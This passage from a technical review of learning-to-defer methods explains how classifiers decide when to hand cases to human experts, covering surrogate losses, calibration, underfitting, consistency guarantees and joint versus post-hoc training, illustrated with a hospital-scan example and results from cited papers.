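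With a decision aid, the human does the routing herself, and the most accurate model may still not be the best one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, considered a person who either accepts the model's recommendation or solves the case on her own. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving the case costs her s in effort. If she is right with probability a on every case, accepting a recommendation with confidence p pays when

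p − (1 − p)β ≥ a − (1 − a)β − s, or p ≥ a − s/(1 + β).

For a person who is always right, with β = 1 and s = 0.5, the confidence threshold is 0.75. She ignores the model's recommendation when its confidence is below that, so lower accuracy on those cases is acceptable if it lets the model be right and confident on more of the others.

Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximize this payoff, using a simulated person who followed the formula exactly. On artificial data designed to show the effect, a linear model's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points, but the payoff from the team's decisions rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real datasets, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, that payoff fell for both types of model tested. For one of the credit datasets and for reoffending, it was exactly 0.500, the same as when the simulated person solves every case alone, so the training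 had apparently produced models that she would never use.

One reason for the failure was that the training objective was an expected payoff based partly on the model's own confidence. This expected payoff usually rose even as the payoff from actual decisions fell. The researchers then searched exhaustively through linear models restricted to two features. On test data, the search found better partners than the standard model for two of the four real datasets, but the gains were at most 0.007. The most accurate model is not always the best partner, but these experiments provide little evidence that a hospital or bank would gain much by training a different one.

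### Using both answers

All the routing rules so far let exactly one party decide, which Punzi and colleagues treat as the defining feature of this type of system. Combining the human's answer with the model's can do better, depending on what kind of mistakes the human makes.

Suppose 100 of the 200 ambiguous scans show disease and 100 are healthy, and the model is right on 70 of each. If the human is right on 68 of each and the two err independently, the best label is always the model's, because the model is slightly more likely to be right when they disagree. Combining their answers therefore gets 140 scans right, the same as the model alone.

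Now suppose that she recognises 95 of the diseased scans but only 41 of the healthy ones. She is still right on 136, but most of her mistakes are healthy scans that she calls diseased. Of the 46 scans she calls healthy, 41 are, so the system should use her label. When she reports disease, she is right on only 95 of 154, so the system should use the model's label instead. If her errors and the model's are independent among scans with the same true label, this gets about 149 ambiguous scans right. The hospital's total rises to about 927, above the maximum of 918 for routing. But getting about nine more scans right takes 200 extra readings, so it is worthwhile only if a reading costs less than about 0.044 times as much as an error.

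Wilder and colleagues have a general rule for this calculation, based on the value of information. The system consults the human if

E[ maxₖ P(y = k | x, m) ] − c > maxₖ pₖ(x),

where the average is over the answers m that she might give. The left side is the expected accuracy of the best label after hearing her answer, less the cost of asking. To use the rule, an engineer has to estimate the label from x, the human's answer from x, and the label from both together.

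Wilder and colleagues built another system that learned its decisions directly, and found that adopting the human's answer worked better than training another model to combine it with the machine's. The example with even mistakes suggests that this is because a human's answer is usually the best final label when she is reliable enough to be worth asking and her mistakes have no pattern.

Combined answers also need their own calibration. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) merges a person's label with a model's probabilities, using a table of how often people mistake each class for another. On the least noisy photographs in one test, the combination's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the model alone. On the noisiest photographs, the combination had the larger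 gap, at 8.0 points versus the model's 6.5. Recalibrating the combination reduced its gap to 3.4.

When the answer is a number, an expert's bias can be easy to remove. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expert, itself a weather model, that follows daily changes well but consistently predicts too high a temperature. Its forecast may not be worth buying if the system has to use it unchanged, but it would be valuable with the bias subtracted. The paper's method chooses an expert and a correction formula before seeing the answer. The final prediction is m + Δ(m − h(x)), where m is the expert's prediction, h(x) is the model's, and Δ is a cubic function of the difference between them.

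The system has to learn the correction from the expert answers it collects. Early corrections are poor, so a useful expert looks worthless, and the system stops querying that expert and never gets the data to improve the correction. The method therefore gives a bonus to experts whose value is still uncertain and allows for the error in a correction that is still being learned.

On four data streams, Montreuil and colleagues' method had lower total costs than seven methods that used answers unchanged. It beat the best of them by about 7% on one set of weather data and by 2% to 3% on the others. A simpler routing method given the same corrections did as well on three of the four streams, so most of the benefit seems to come from correcting the answers. All the experts were simulated sensors or trained models. The guarantee assumes that a fixed formula describes each expert's best correction,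 which may not hold for a person who gets tired or learns from feedback.

A system can also give the expert extra information to improve their answer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* presents a method that selects both the expert and the information. For each expert, it finds the option with the lowest expected error plus fee, which may be no extra information, and then it compares the experts. If seeing an earlier scan raised the human's accuracy on ambiguous scans from 68% to 78%, she would become the better choice as long as the fees for her time and the retrieval totaled less than 0.08 of an error.

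The gains in the paper's experiments were small. On a fact-checking task, the average loss including fees was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a more standard way of training the same choice. On fraud detection, it was 0.253 compared with 0.258. The experts were again models. The researchers measured these losses on development data they had also used to choose some settings.

### When the model is better on every kind of case

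In the second hospital, the deferral rule sends the human no scans, even if her time is free, because the model is better on every identifiable kind of scan. But that finding comes from comparing the model with one person working unaided, on scans grouped by the information available to the model.

Her answers may still separate scans that the model cannot tell apart. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) test for this by asking whether the human's judgement helps to predict the outcome within a group of cases that the model cannot distinguish. If it does, she is using information that the model lacks. They proved that adding her judgement in such groups improves on any feasible algorithmic predictor, and found real tasks where it helped on specific cases even though algorithms were often more accurate than people on average. A better prediction may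 still lead to the same label. On the ambiguous scans, the human with even mistakes passes the test because the model's label is right 83% of the time when she agrees with it and 52% when she disagrees, but the model's label is the best answer in both cases.

The test's result depends on which models it considers. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) defines groups of cases that no model in a chosen class can usefully separate. If the class contains only simple models, a human may pass the test by noticing something in a scan that a larger model would also have found. That advantage could disappear with the next model, whereas an advantage based on information the model doesn't receive would last until someone added that information to its input.

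She could also look only for the model's obvious mistakes. Peng and colleagues suggest that this arrangement can offer guarantees. It improves the results if she is more accurate than the model on the scans where she overrides it, even if she isn't more accurate on any whole kind of scan. If she overrode 20 answers and was right on 15 of them, the second hospital's total would rise from 906 to 916. But she would have to look at every scan the model answers, which would lose the time that routing saves, and the experiment by Green and Chen suggests that people are poor judges of when to override.

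A model that is more accurate than each doctor alone may still be less accurate than a majority vote of three. If their errors were independent, a majority of three doctors from the second hospital would be right on 75.8% of ambiguous scans and 87.6% of unusual ones, ahead of the model on both. If the doctors' errors overlap heavily and they have no information that the model lacks, sending them scans would not improve accuracy. The hospital would still need people to label a new sample from time to time, because the comparison between doctors and model holds only for the scans on which it was measured.

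## How are the model and the deferral rule trained together?

Joint training usually fits one network with an output for each label and an extra output for deferral. The same weights then determine which label the system would give a scan and whether a human reads it instead. The natural objective is the system's error rate, L(h, r), on past cases that record x, y and m.

The classifier and the deferral rule depend on each other because a classifier's mistake counts only if the rule keeps the scan, and the best rule depends on where the classifier makes mistakes. Networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many tiny changes to the weights, each in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. This doesn't work when the objective is the error rate, because a tiny change almost never alters the system's decision on any scan. The number of errors usually stays the same whichever way the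 weights move, then jumps when a decision flips. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, which changes smoothly with the weights.

### Adding "defer" to the list of labels

Mozannar and Sontag built their surrogate by treating deferral as one more class. For a task with K labels, the network computes K + 1 scores, g₁ to g_K for the labels and g_⊥ for deferral. The system outputs the label with the highest score unless g_⊥ is higher, in which case the expert answers.

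Each option then gets a loss on each past case. The correct label has a loss of 0 and every other label has a loss of 1. Deferring has a loss of 0 if the expert was right on that case and 1 if the expert was wrong. The average loss of the chosen options equals L(h, r), so routing becomes a classification problem with K + 1 options and known losses. Unlike in ordinary classification, two options can be right at once, because deferring is also right whenever the expert was.

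The softmax function turns the scores into outputs that sum to 1. Call them s₁ to s_K for the labels and d for deferral. Ordinary classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, −log s_y, which is 0 when the correct label has an output of 1 and grows without limit as that output falls towards 0. Mozannar and Sontag apply the same penalty to every option, weighted by how much cheaper the option is than the most expensive one:

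−Σᵢ (highest cost − cost of option i) · log(output of option i).

If the expert was wrong, the correct label is the only option cheaper than the maximum, so the loss is −log s_y. If the expert was right, deferral has a weight of 1 as well, and the loss becomes −log s_y − log d. One formula covers both cases:

L_CE = −log s_y − 1{m = y} · log d.

The second term rewards deferral only where the expert was right. Raising s_y lowers d in the cases the expert got wrong, because the outputs must sum to 1.

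### What the network learns to output

Consider all the cases that share an input x. Label i is right with probability pᵢ(x), or P(Y = i | x), and the expert is right with probability q, which is short for the a(x) of the previous section. The average loss on these cases is

−Σᵢ pᵢ(x) log sᵢ − q log d.

The weights pᵢ(x) sum to 1, so all the weights together sum to 1 + q. Dividing each one by 1 + q gives a set of probabilities, and cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs match the probabilities that weight them. At the optimum, therefore,

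sᵢ = P(Y = i | x) / (1 + q) and d = q / (1 + q).

Every output has the same denominator, so deferral has the highest output when q is above the largest pᵢ(x). This is the best possible rule from the previous section, so the loss is consistent.

For example, the pixels of an unusual scan might give the likelier label a probability of 0.80 and the other 0.20, while the human is right with probability 0.92. The denominator is then 1 + 0.92 = 1.92. The outputs are 0.80/1.92 = 0.417 and 0.20/1.92 = 0.104 for the two labels, and 0.92/1.92 = 0.479 for deferral. The system defers because the deferral output is the largest. On a routine scan where the human is right with probability 0.95, the denominator is 1.95, and the system predicts because the likelier label has the largest output.

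| Kind of scan | Likelier label | Other label | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 0.417 | 0.104 | 0.479 | Defer |
| Routine | 0.503 | 0.010 | 0.487 | Predict |
| Ambiguous | 0.417 | 0.179 | 0.405 | Predict |

These decisions get 918 scans right, the most that routing can achieve in this hospital. The more likely label has the same output on unusual and ambiguous scans, even though the model's confidence is higher on the unusual ones, so a label's output alone doesn't measure confidence. Dividing the output by 1 − d recovers the label's probability, which is 0.80 for the unusual scan and 0.70 for the ambiguous one.

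An engineer can add this method to an existing network by attaching one more output and changing the loss. The loss is convex in the scores, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, but it is not convex in the weights of a deep network. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 proof that any consistent loss for ordinary classification can replace the cross-entropy in both terms.

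When the expert is right, one term of L_CE favours predicting the label and the other favours deferring. Mozannar and Sontag therefore added an optional weight α on the label term for those cases. An α below 1 lets the classifier focus less on cases that the expert gets right. But Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that the loss is consistent only if α is 1. In the hospital example, if the human errs equally often on both labels, an α of 0.95 would be enough to make deferral the highest output on all 1,000 scans. The system would then get 893 right instead of 918. An engineer who uses α has to tune it on held-out cases.

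### Why the deferral output can imply more than 100% accuracy

A hospital may want to know q itself, for example to warn a doctor that she is likely to be wrong about a scan or to decide whether her reading is worth its cost. Rearranging d = q/(1 + q) gives q = d/(1 − d). For the unusual scan, this gives 0.479/0.521 = 0.92, the correct value.

At the optimum, d never exceeds 0.5, because q never exceeds 1. But the softmax allows any d between 0 and 1, and a trained network is never exactly at the optimum. If d is 0.52 on the unusual scan, the formula gives the human a 108% chance of being right. The formula also magnifies smaller errors. An output of 0.499, only 0.02 too high, implies she is almost never wrong.

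Verma and Nalisnick trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 1 on 39.4% of the test images. Rounding those values down to 1 still left an average gap of 7.58 percentage points between estimated and actual accuracy. Using d directly as the estimate left gaps above 30 points.

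They suggest an extreme case that may explain the overshoot. Suppose there are two labels, the input gives no clue which is right, and the expert is always right. The best outputs under L_CE are 0.25 for each label and 0.5 for deferring. A network that learned outputs close to 0, 0 and 1 would defer just as correctly, even though the probability computed from them would be impossible. Those outputs also seem a more natural description of a useless classifier beside a perfect expert.

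Their repair is one-vs-all training, which replaces the single choice among K + 1 options with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions. One question per label asks whether that label is right, and the last asks whether the expert is right. With φ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the loss is

φ(g_y) + Σ φ(−gⱼ) over the wrong labels j + 1{m = y} · φ(g_⊥) + 1{m ≠ y} · φ(−g_⊥).

The estimate of q is now 1/(1 + e^(−g_⊥)), which always lies between 0 and 1. On an unusual scan, the ideal outputs are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.92, with no conversion needed. Verma and Nalisnick proved that this loss is also consistent, and in the same simulation it reduced the gap to 3.01 points. Its drawback is that the label probabilities no longer have to sum to 1, because the network estimates each one separately.

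Cao and colleagues argue that the softmax was not to blame. They proved that the impossible values can arise with any loss that follows the same recipe and treats all K + 1 options interchangeably. The options are not interchangeable, since exactly one label is right but the expert may be right or wrong whatever the label is. Their asymmetric softmax computes the label probabilities from the K label scores alone. For deferral, it uses

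d = e^(g_⊥) / (e^(g_⊥) + the sum of e^(gⱼ) over all labels except the highest-scoring one).

The numerator is part of the denominator, so d cannot exceed 1. The highest-scoring label's probability has the same formula, with that label's score in place of g_⊥, so d is larger than that probability exactly when g_⊥ is the highest score. The same outputs therefore give both the deferral decision and a valid estimate of q.

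Cao and colleagues compared the two losses on CIFAR-100, using a simulated expert who was 94% accurate on 60 of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest. System error was similar, at 18.7% for the original loss and 19.3% for the asymmetric softmax. But the asymmetric softmax reduced the gap between estimated and actual expert accuracy from 11.1 points to 6.0, and raised coverage from 40% to 85%. The system trained with the original loss had sent the expert many images that the classifier could have labelled about as well. On photographs with added noise, with answers recorded from real people, the asymmetric softmax reduced system error from 15.1% to 12.6% and the gap from 22.9 points to 8.1.

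### Why charging for the expert weakens the classifier

The experiments above assume that the expert's time is free. If each consultation costs c, deferring costs c when the expert is right and 1 + c when the expert is wrong. Mozannar and Sontag's formula weights each option by how far its cost falls below the highest cost. When the expert is wrong, deferral has the highest cost, 1 + c, and predicting a wrong label costs 1, so every wrong label receives a weight of c. Minimizing the loss then leads the network to spread some of its output over wrong labels.

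Suppose a task has 100 labels and a consultation cost of 0.1, and the expert always gets one case wrong even though its label is certain. For that case, the correct label has a weight of 1.1 and the 99 wrong labels have 0.1 each, for a total of 11. The best possible output for the correct label is therefore 1.1/11, or 0.10, compared with 0.009 for each wrong label. With two labels, as in the hospital, the correct label would get 0.917, so the problem mainly affects tasks with many labels.

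The correct label still gets the highest score, so the loss remains consistent. But a network trained on a limited sample makes small errors in its outputs, and with margins this narrow, they can easily give a wrong label the highest score. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues showed this effect on CIFAR-100 in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022), using a larger network in place of the human expert. As the consultation cost rose, the classifier underfit, becoming less accurate even on its training images. They found the same problem in one-vs-all training.

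One repair from Narasimhan and colleagues is to leave the cost c out of training. The network learns the label probabilities and the expert's accuracy q with c set to 0, and the system subtracts c from its estimate of q only when it decides whether to defer. A hospital could then change its estimate of what a reading costs without retraining anything. They proved that this rule loses little if both sets of probabilities are accurate, so it depends on the calibration repairs described above. They recommend a softmax for the labels and a yes-or-no prediction of whether the expert is correct. Their other repair freezes the classifier and retrains only the deferral output with the cost included, which is a form of post-hoc deferral.

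*Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) trains the model and the deferral rule in a single round. When the expert is wrong, its loss puts the extra weight of c only on the label that the network currently ranks first. In the 100-label example, once the correct label ranks first, it receives all the weight, and its best output rises from 0.10 to 1. If a wrong label ranks first early in training, its weight is only 0.1, compared with 1 for the correct label, so training still favours the correct one. Liu and colleagues proved that this change preserves consistency for the original loss, one-vs-all training and the asymmetric softmax.

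Later work also separates the quantities that the extra class merged. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) uses one loss term for the label probabilities and another for each expert's accuracy. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) studies underfitting in systems with several experts.

### What happens when the model is too simple

Consistency assumes that the network can represent any function of x, so it guarantees nothing for a linear model. Teams often have reason to use small models, because each training case needs both a correct label and an expert's answer, which makes large datasets expensive. It has also become common to train only the last, linear layer of an existing network.

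In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed data much like Mozannar and Sontag's earlier two-group example, with a straight boundary between the groups. A linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could therefore together make no errors, but training with either L_CE or the one-vs-all loss failed to find that pair.

The reason is that the −log s_y term of L_CE applies even to cases that the system defers. Suppose the human is right on a case and the network outputs 0.98 for deferral, 0.01 for the correct label and 0.01 for a wrong one. The system defers and gets the case right, but L_CE is about 4.6, almost all of it from the low score on the correct label. Training a linear classifier to reduce this loss shifts its decision boundary to fit cases that the human will decide.

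A loss avoids this failure if it has **realizable consistency**, which means that minimising it over the chosen class always finds a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, if the class contains such a pair.

Finding such a pair can be hard for any method. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, even when a perfect linear pair exists, no fast algorithm can be sure of finding a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless the widely believed conjecture that NP differs from RP is false. Their proof uses a human who always answers 0, so the system can answer 1 only on cases that the rule keeps and the classifier labels 1. These cases lie in the overlap between one side of one plane and one side of another, and fitting such an overlap to data was already known to be hard. Without deferral, finding a perfect linear classifier is easy when one exists. The hardness result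 describes the worst case, and many real datasets may be easier.

### Solving the problem exactly

For moderate amounts of data, it is possible to minimise the actual number of errors on the training cases. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1 and everything else is linear. For each case i there is a variable rᵢ, equal to 1 if the system defers, and a variable tᵢ, equal to 1 if the classifier is wrong. The classifier's mistake counts only if the system keeps the case, which gives the product (1 − rᵢ)tᵢ. Products are not linear, but because both variables are 0 or 1, this one always equals the larger of 0 and tᵢ − rᵢ. The program therefore minimises

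Σᵢ (eᵢ + rᵢ · 1{mᵢ ≠ yᵢ}), with eᵢ ≥ tᵢ − rᵢ and eᵢ ≥ 0.

Further constraints tie rᵢ and tᵢ to the two linear functions. The hospital's 1,000 scans would need 2,000 yes-or-no variables. Commercial solvers can handle fairly large programs of this type, but solving time becomes a problem on large datasets. A designer can, however, add requirements directly, such as Σᵢ rᵢ ≤ 100 to limit the human to 100 of those scans.

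An exact solution on the training cases can still do worse on new ones. Mozannar and colleagues proved a bound on the difference that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, but the bound is very loose. With 30 measurements per scan, weights of at most 1 and the hospital's human error rate of 10.7%, the bound's allowance for sampling error would stay above 100% until the hospital had about 290,000 scans.

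### A loss for limited models

For larger problems, Mozannar and colleagues proposed a new surrogate:

L_RS = −2 log(s_y + 1{m = y} · d).

When the expert is wrong, L_RS is twice the ordinary cross-entropy. When the expert is right, the model can split its probability between the correct label and deferral in any way without changing the loss, so it does not need to fit the cases it will defer. In the example where L_CE was 4.6, L_RS is 0.02. For an unusual scan in the hospital, assuming the human errs equally often on both labels, the best outputs are 0.258 and 0.021 for the two labels and 0.721 for deferral. For a routine scan, they are 0.721, 0.001 and 0.278. The decisions are the same as under L_CE, but the margins are wider.

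L_RS has been proved to have realizable consistency for linear models and common neural networks. The loss cannot be convex, because a convex loss with this property would give a fast solution to a problem that has been proved hard. Gradient descent could therefore get stuck in principle, but it reached zero training error in experiments on perfectly solvable linear data.

Another experiment used noisier artificial data, with 1,000 training cases and a simulated human. The best achievable error was 7.5%. The exact program had an error of 11.2%, L_RS 17.8%, and L_CE, the best of the earlier methods, 21.4%. Since the exact program minimises training errors directly, most of its 3.7 points of excess error probably come from the limited sample. L_RS has a further 6.6 points of error because it uses a surrogate.

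A classifier trained with L_RS may perform poorly on deferred cases, which is a problem if the human is unavailable and the model must handle every case. Mozannar and colleagues suggest mixing L_RS with ordinary cross-entropy on all cases. This gives up realizable consistency and requires tuning a threshold on held-out data.

### What the guarantees cover

Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether L_RS was also consistent in the original sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that it is. Neither property implies the other, as the older losses show. The loss from *Predict Responsibly* (2017) combines the classifier's loss and the human's loss, weighted by the probability of deferring.

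| Loss | Consistent | Realizable consistency | Convex in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted losses (2017) | No | Yes | No |
| L_CE (2020) | Yes | No | Yes |
| One-vs-all (2022) | Yes | No | Yes |
| L_RS (2023) | Yes | Yes | No |

The proof for L_RS covers only the case where consulting the expert is free. The same 2024 paper offers a related loss that allows for other costs. If C is the cost of deferring a case, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss simplifies to 1 − s_y − (1 − C)d. This is the average cost of a system that picks each option at random, with a probability equal to the network's output for that option. The loss is close to the quantity the designer wants to minimise, but training with it can be slow because its gradient almost vanishes when the network is confidently wrong.

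Both kinds of consistency describe what happens at the exact minimum of the loss, which training never quite reaches. A consistency bound covers networks that fall short of it. For the asymmetric softmax, Cao and colleagues proved that

system error − lowest possible system error ≤ √(2 × excess loss),

where the excess loss is how far the surrogate lies above its minimum. The same bound applies to the classifier's error on all cases, including the ones it defers. The square root makes it demanding. An excess loss of 0.005 guarantees only that system error is within 10 percentage points of the best possible, and a guarantee of 1 point requires an excess loss of 0.00005.

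*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) extends all these guarantees to several experts and explains how the guarantees differ. A consistency bound for a restricted class of models contains an extra term, which need not vanish even when some pair in the class makes no errors. A loss with such a bound can therefore still miss the perfect pair, as L_CE does. Realizable consistency covers that situation but gives no guarantee for data on which every available pair makes some errors, as in most real tasks. The paper also proves stronger bounds for data with little noise, which lies between these two cases.

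In practice, the losses have differed little in accuracy. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six of them on three datasets with answers recorded from real people. System accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 92.2% on hate speech, from 66.0% to 66.8% on predictions of reoffending, and from 96.3% to 96.8% on photographs. With three runs per loss, most of these differences are within the variation between runs. Coverage varied much more, from 45% to 59% on hate speech. The choice of loss affected the share of cases sent to the human more than it affected system accuracy, as in the CIFAR-100 experiment by Cao and colleagues.

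These consistency results don't establish how many past cases are enough, or whether gradient descent will find a good minimum. They also assume that future cases and experts resemble the recorded ones. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes this limit on its own guarantees and adds that a shift in the data could reduce performance substantially. A change of staff would have a similar effect. If a new doctor who is right on 75% of unusual scans replaced the one who was right on 92%, the trained rule would still send her all 100. The system would then get 686 + 140 + 75 = 901 scans right, five fewer than the model alone.

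## Does joint training beat a deferral rule added afterwards?

Joint training tends to do better when the model is small or training data is scarce. Otherwise the difference is usually slight, and it disappears with unlimited data and an unrestricted model. The best classifier then picks the most probable label for every case, whoever the human is, so a hospital could train it first and add the best deferral rule later without losing any accuracy.

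Researchers most often compare joint training with the confidence baseline, which Mozannar and Sontag take from Raghu and colleagues. An engineer trains a classifier on the correct labels, then trains a second model to predict whether the expert will be right. The system defers a case to the expert if the expert's predicted chance of being right is higher than the classifier's confidence.

### What a small model gains

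A small model cannot fit every kind of case, and joint training lets it sacrifice accuracy on the cases that the human will answer. Suppose the hospital's network can only become one of the two models compared earlier. Training on the labels alone would select the general model, which gets more scans right by itself (906 against 888). But when the human reads the unusual scans, the system gets 930 right with the specialised model and 918 with the general one, so joint training would select the specialised model.

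Likewise, in the two-group example from Mozannar and Sontag, no deferral rule can correct a straight line that an engineer has already fitted to both groups. The researchers simulated a version of this example 200 times, with linear models, 1,000 training cases and an expert who followed the best possible rule for one group. Joint training beat the confidence baseline by 6.4 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 9.1. But it did so only when they set α, the weight on the label term for cases the expert gets right, to 0, which let the classifier ignore those cases. With α at 0.5 or 1, joint training only matched the baseline, because the line still had to fit cases that the expert would answer.

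Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, worked out how large the gap between the two approaches can get. The construction in their proof can be illustrated with a linear classifier. Four types of scan sit at the corners of a square, with disease at two opposite corners and healthy scans at the other two. A straight line can classify at most three corners correctly. The four types are almost equally common, but the first is slightly more common and the fourth slightly rarer. The human is right about the first and wrong about the fourth.

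A classifier trained on its own gets the fourth corner wrong, because that causes the fewest mistakes. The human is wrong there too, so no deferral rule can prevent errors on about a quarter of all scans. Joint training can produce a classifier that gets the first corner wrong instead and sends those scans to the human, so that the system makes no errors.

The general result uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which a class of models can reproduce every possible labelling. For straight lines in a plane it is 3. If the classifiers have VC dimension d_H, then some mixture of cases and some human will produce a gap of at least

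1 / (d_H + 1).

That is 25 percentage points for lines in a plane and about 3 points for a linear model with 30 measurements per scan. It is negligible for a network whose VC dimension is in the millions. Charusaie and colleagues also proved an upper bound of d_R / d_H, where d_R is the VC dimension of the deferral rules. This bound holds for the most favourable classes of each size. It is informative only if the deferral rule is much simpler than the classifier, because it reaches 100% when the two are equally complex.

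These are worst cases, and ordinary data may produce much smaller gaps. Charusaie and colleagues looked for the same trend in practice by training small networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. The advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged the classifier and kept the deferral rule the same size.

### The experiments of 2020

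In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag compared joint training with the confidence baseline on several datasets. They simulated every expert, in one case by drawing answers from those given by real people.

| Task | Simulated human | Joint training | Confidence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images | Perfect on five classes, guesses on five | 70.12% | 62.33% |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | Average annotator, 95.22% accurate alone | 96.29% | 95.09% |
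| Hate speech | Less reliable on tweets in African-American English | 92.91% | 92.42% |

The largest difference was on CIFAR-10 and came from cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 2,000. With the full set, joint training led by an average of only 1.0 point across experts who knew different numbers of classes. The researchers had also deliberately weakened the network, which was 90.5% accurate alone. The same type of network can reach 96.2% with tuning and altered copies of the training images.

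Joint training's lead with 2,000 images may come from using one network for both classifying and deferring, rather than from specialisation. The baseline trained two networks, each of which had to learn to recognise objects from those few images. A post-hoc rule that reused what the classifier had already learned might have closed some of the gap, but the experiment did not include one.

CIFAR-10H adds about fifty crowdworkers' answers to each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and the simulated annotator drew one of these answers at random for each photograph. The baseline did slightly worse than this annotator working alone. The jointly trained system deferred 48% of the photographs and the baseline only 21%, so some of the 1.2-point lead may come from the extra human work.

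The joint method also needed an extra step on CIFAR-10H. The researchers had annotators' answers for only 5,000 of the training photographs, so they first trained a model to predict the annotator's mistakes on 50,000 others. When they instead trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 and then switched to the joint loss for the 5,000, accuracy was 96.03%. A team that already had a classifier could therefore get most of the gain, as long as it could continue training that classifier.

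On hate speech, the half-point difference is close to the variation between the five random splits of the data. A third system, which was given the simulated moderator's accuracy and the dialect of each tweet, scored only 93.22%, so neither method had much room to improve.

A test on chest X-rays equalised the number of deferrals. The simulated radiologist was usually more accurate on X-rays that showed medical support devices, as a doctor who knew the patient's history might be. The test measured AUROC for the diagnosis, which is the probability that the system scores a diseased X-ray higher than a healthy one.

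The best AUROC under joint training was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than the baseline's, depending on the condition, when the radiologist was always right on X-rays with devices present and right 70% of the time on the rest. The gain was at most 0.010 when the radiologist was right 70% of the time on every X-ray. Joint training helps more when the human's accuracy varies between cases, because a classifier cannot specialise around a human who is equally accurate on every case.

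In the X-ray experiments, joint training kept improving as the training set grew, while the baselines levelled off. This does not fit the idea that joint training mainly helps when data is scarce. Tuning may explain part of this pattern, because the researchers chose α separately for each condition to maximise the system's AUROC on validation data.

### Did the advantage last?

Later work supports joint training for small models, but only with a suitable loss. On the linear data where the earlier joint losses missed an error-free pair of classifier and deferral rule, Mozannar and colleagues found that confidence methods missed it too. By the two-group argument, joint training should help most in this setting, but the gain appeared only with L_RS or an exact solver.

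Narasimhan and colleagues found that joint training can make larger models underfit, which makes the classifier worse. With several experts, Verma and colleagues (2023) got better results by training the classifier and the deferral rule separately than by using their own joint softmax loss. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) attributes that result to the softmax loss's poor calibration.

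*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* attributes part of the problem to using one set of scores for both labels and experts. If six of eight experts are right about a case, the loss L_CE gives that case seven times the weight it would have in ordinary training. Easy cases on which the experts agree then account for most of the training signal, and cases where the choice between model and human is close account for less.

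The paper's remedy is to separate the loss terms for labels and experts. In its comparison, this was the only method that beat an ordinary classifier working alone on all three real datasets, including CIFAR-10H. The method still trains everything jointly, but its label term covers every case and does not make the classifier specialise. In that respect it is closer to the confidence baseline than to the two-group argument. Its success suggests that, for networks of ordinary size, good estimates of who will be right matter more than a specialised classifier.

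### Adding a rule to a model that stays fixed

An organisation that buys its model, or cannot afford to retrain it, has to use post-hoc deferral. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) points out that this task reduces to ordinary classification when there is one expert and all mistakes count equally. An engineer can discard past cases where the model and the human were both right or both wrong, because the choice between them makes no difference there. Any standard classification method can then be used on the remaining cases to learn to predict which of the two is right.

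If the model's and the human's errors are independent within each kind of scan, exactly one of them is right on only about 158 of the hospital's 1,000 scans, so a deferral rule has few examples to learn from. About 25 of these are unusual scans, and the human is right on 18 of them, which clearly favours deferring. About 86 are ambiguous scans, of which the model is right on 45 and the human on 41. The rule would need many more ambiguous scans to learn reliably that the model should keep them.

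Post-hoc rules can have guarantees too. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) presents losses for fitting the rule to a trained classifier, with both consistency bounds and realizable consistency. But these guarantees cover only the rule, and fitting it doesn't change the classifier. If the classifier misclassifies the fourth corner of the square, even the best rule leaves the system wrong on a quarter of the scans.

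*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, from May 2026, compares the model and the expert differently, using two weighted versions of the past data. One gives more weight to cases the model handles well, and the other to cases the expert handles well. In the simplest form, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong answer has a weight of e^(−1/γ), where γ is a constant the designer chooses. A small network learns to tell the two versions apart. The system defers a case if the ratio of the model's weight to the expert's falls below a threshold.

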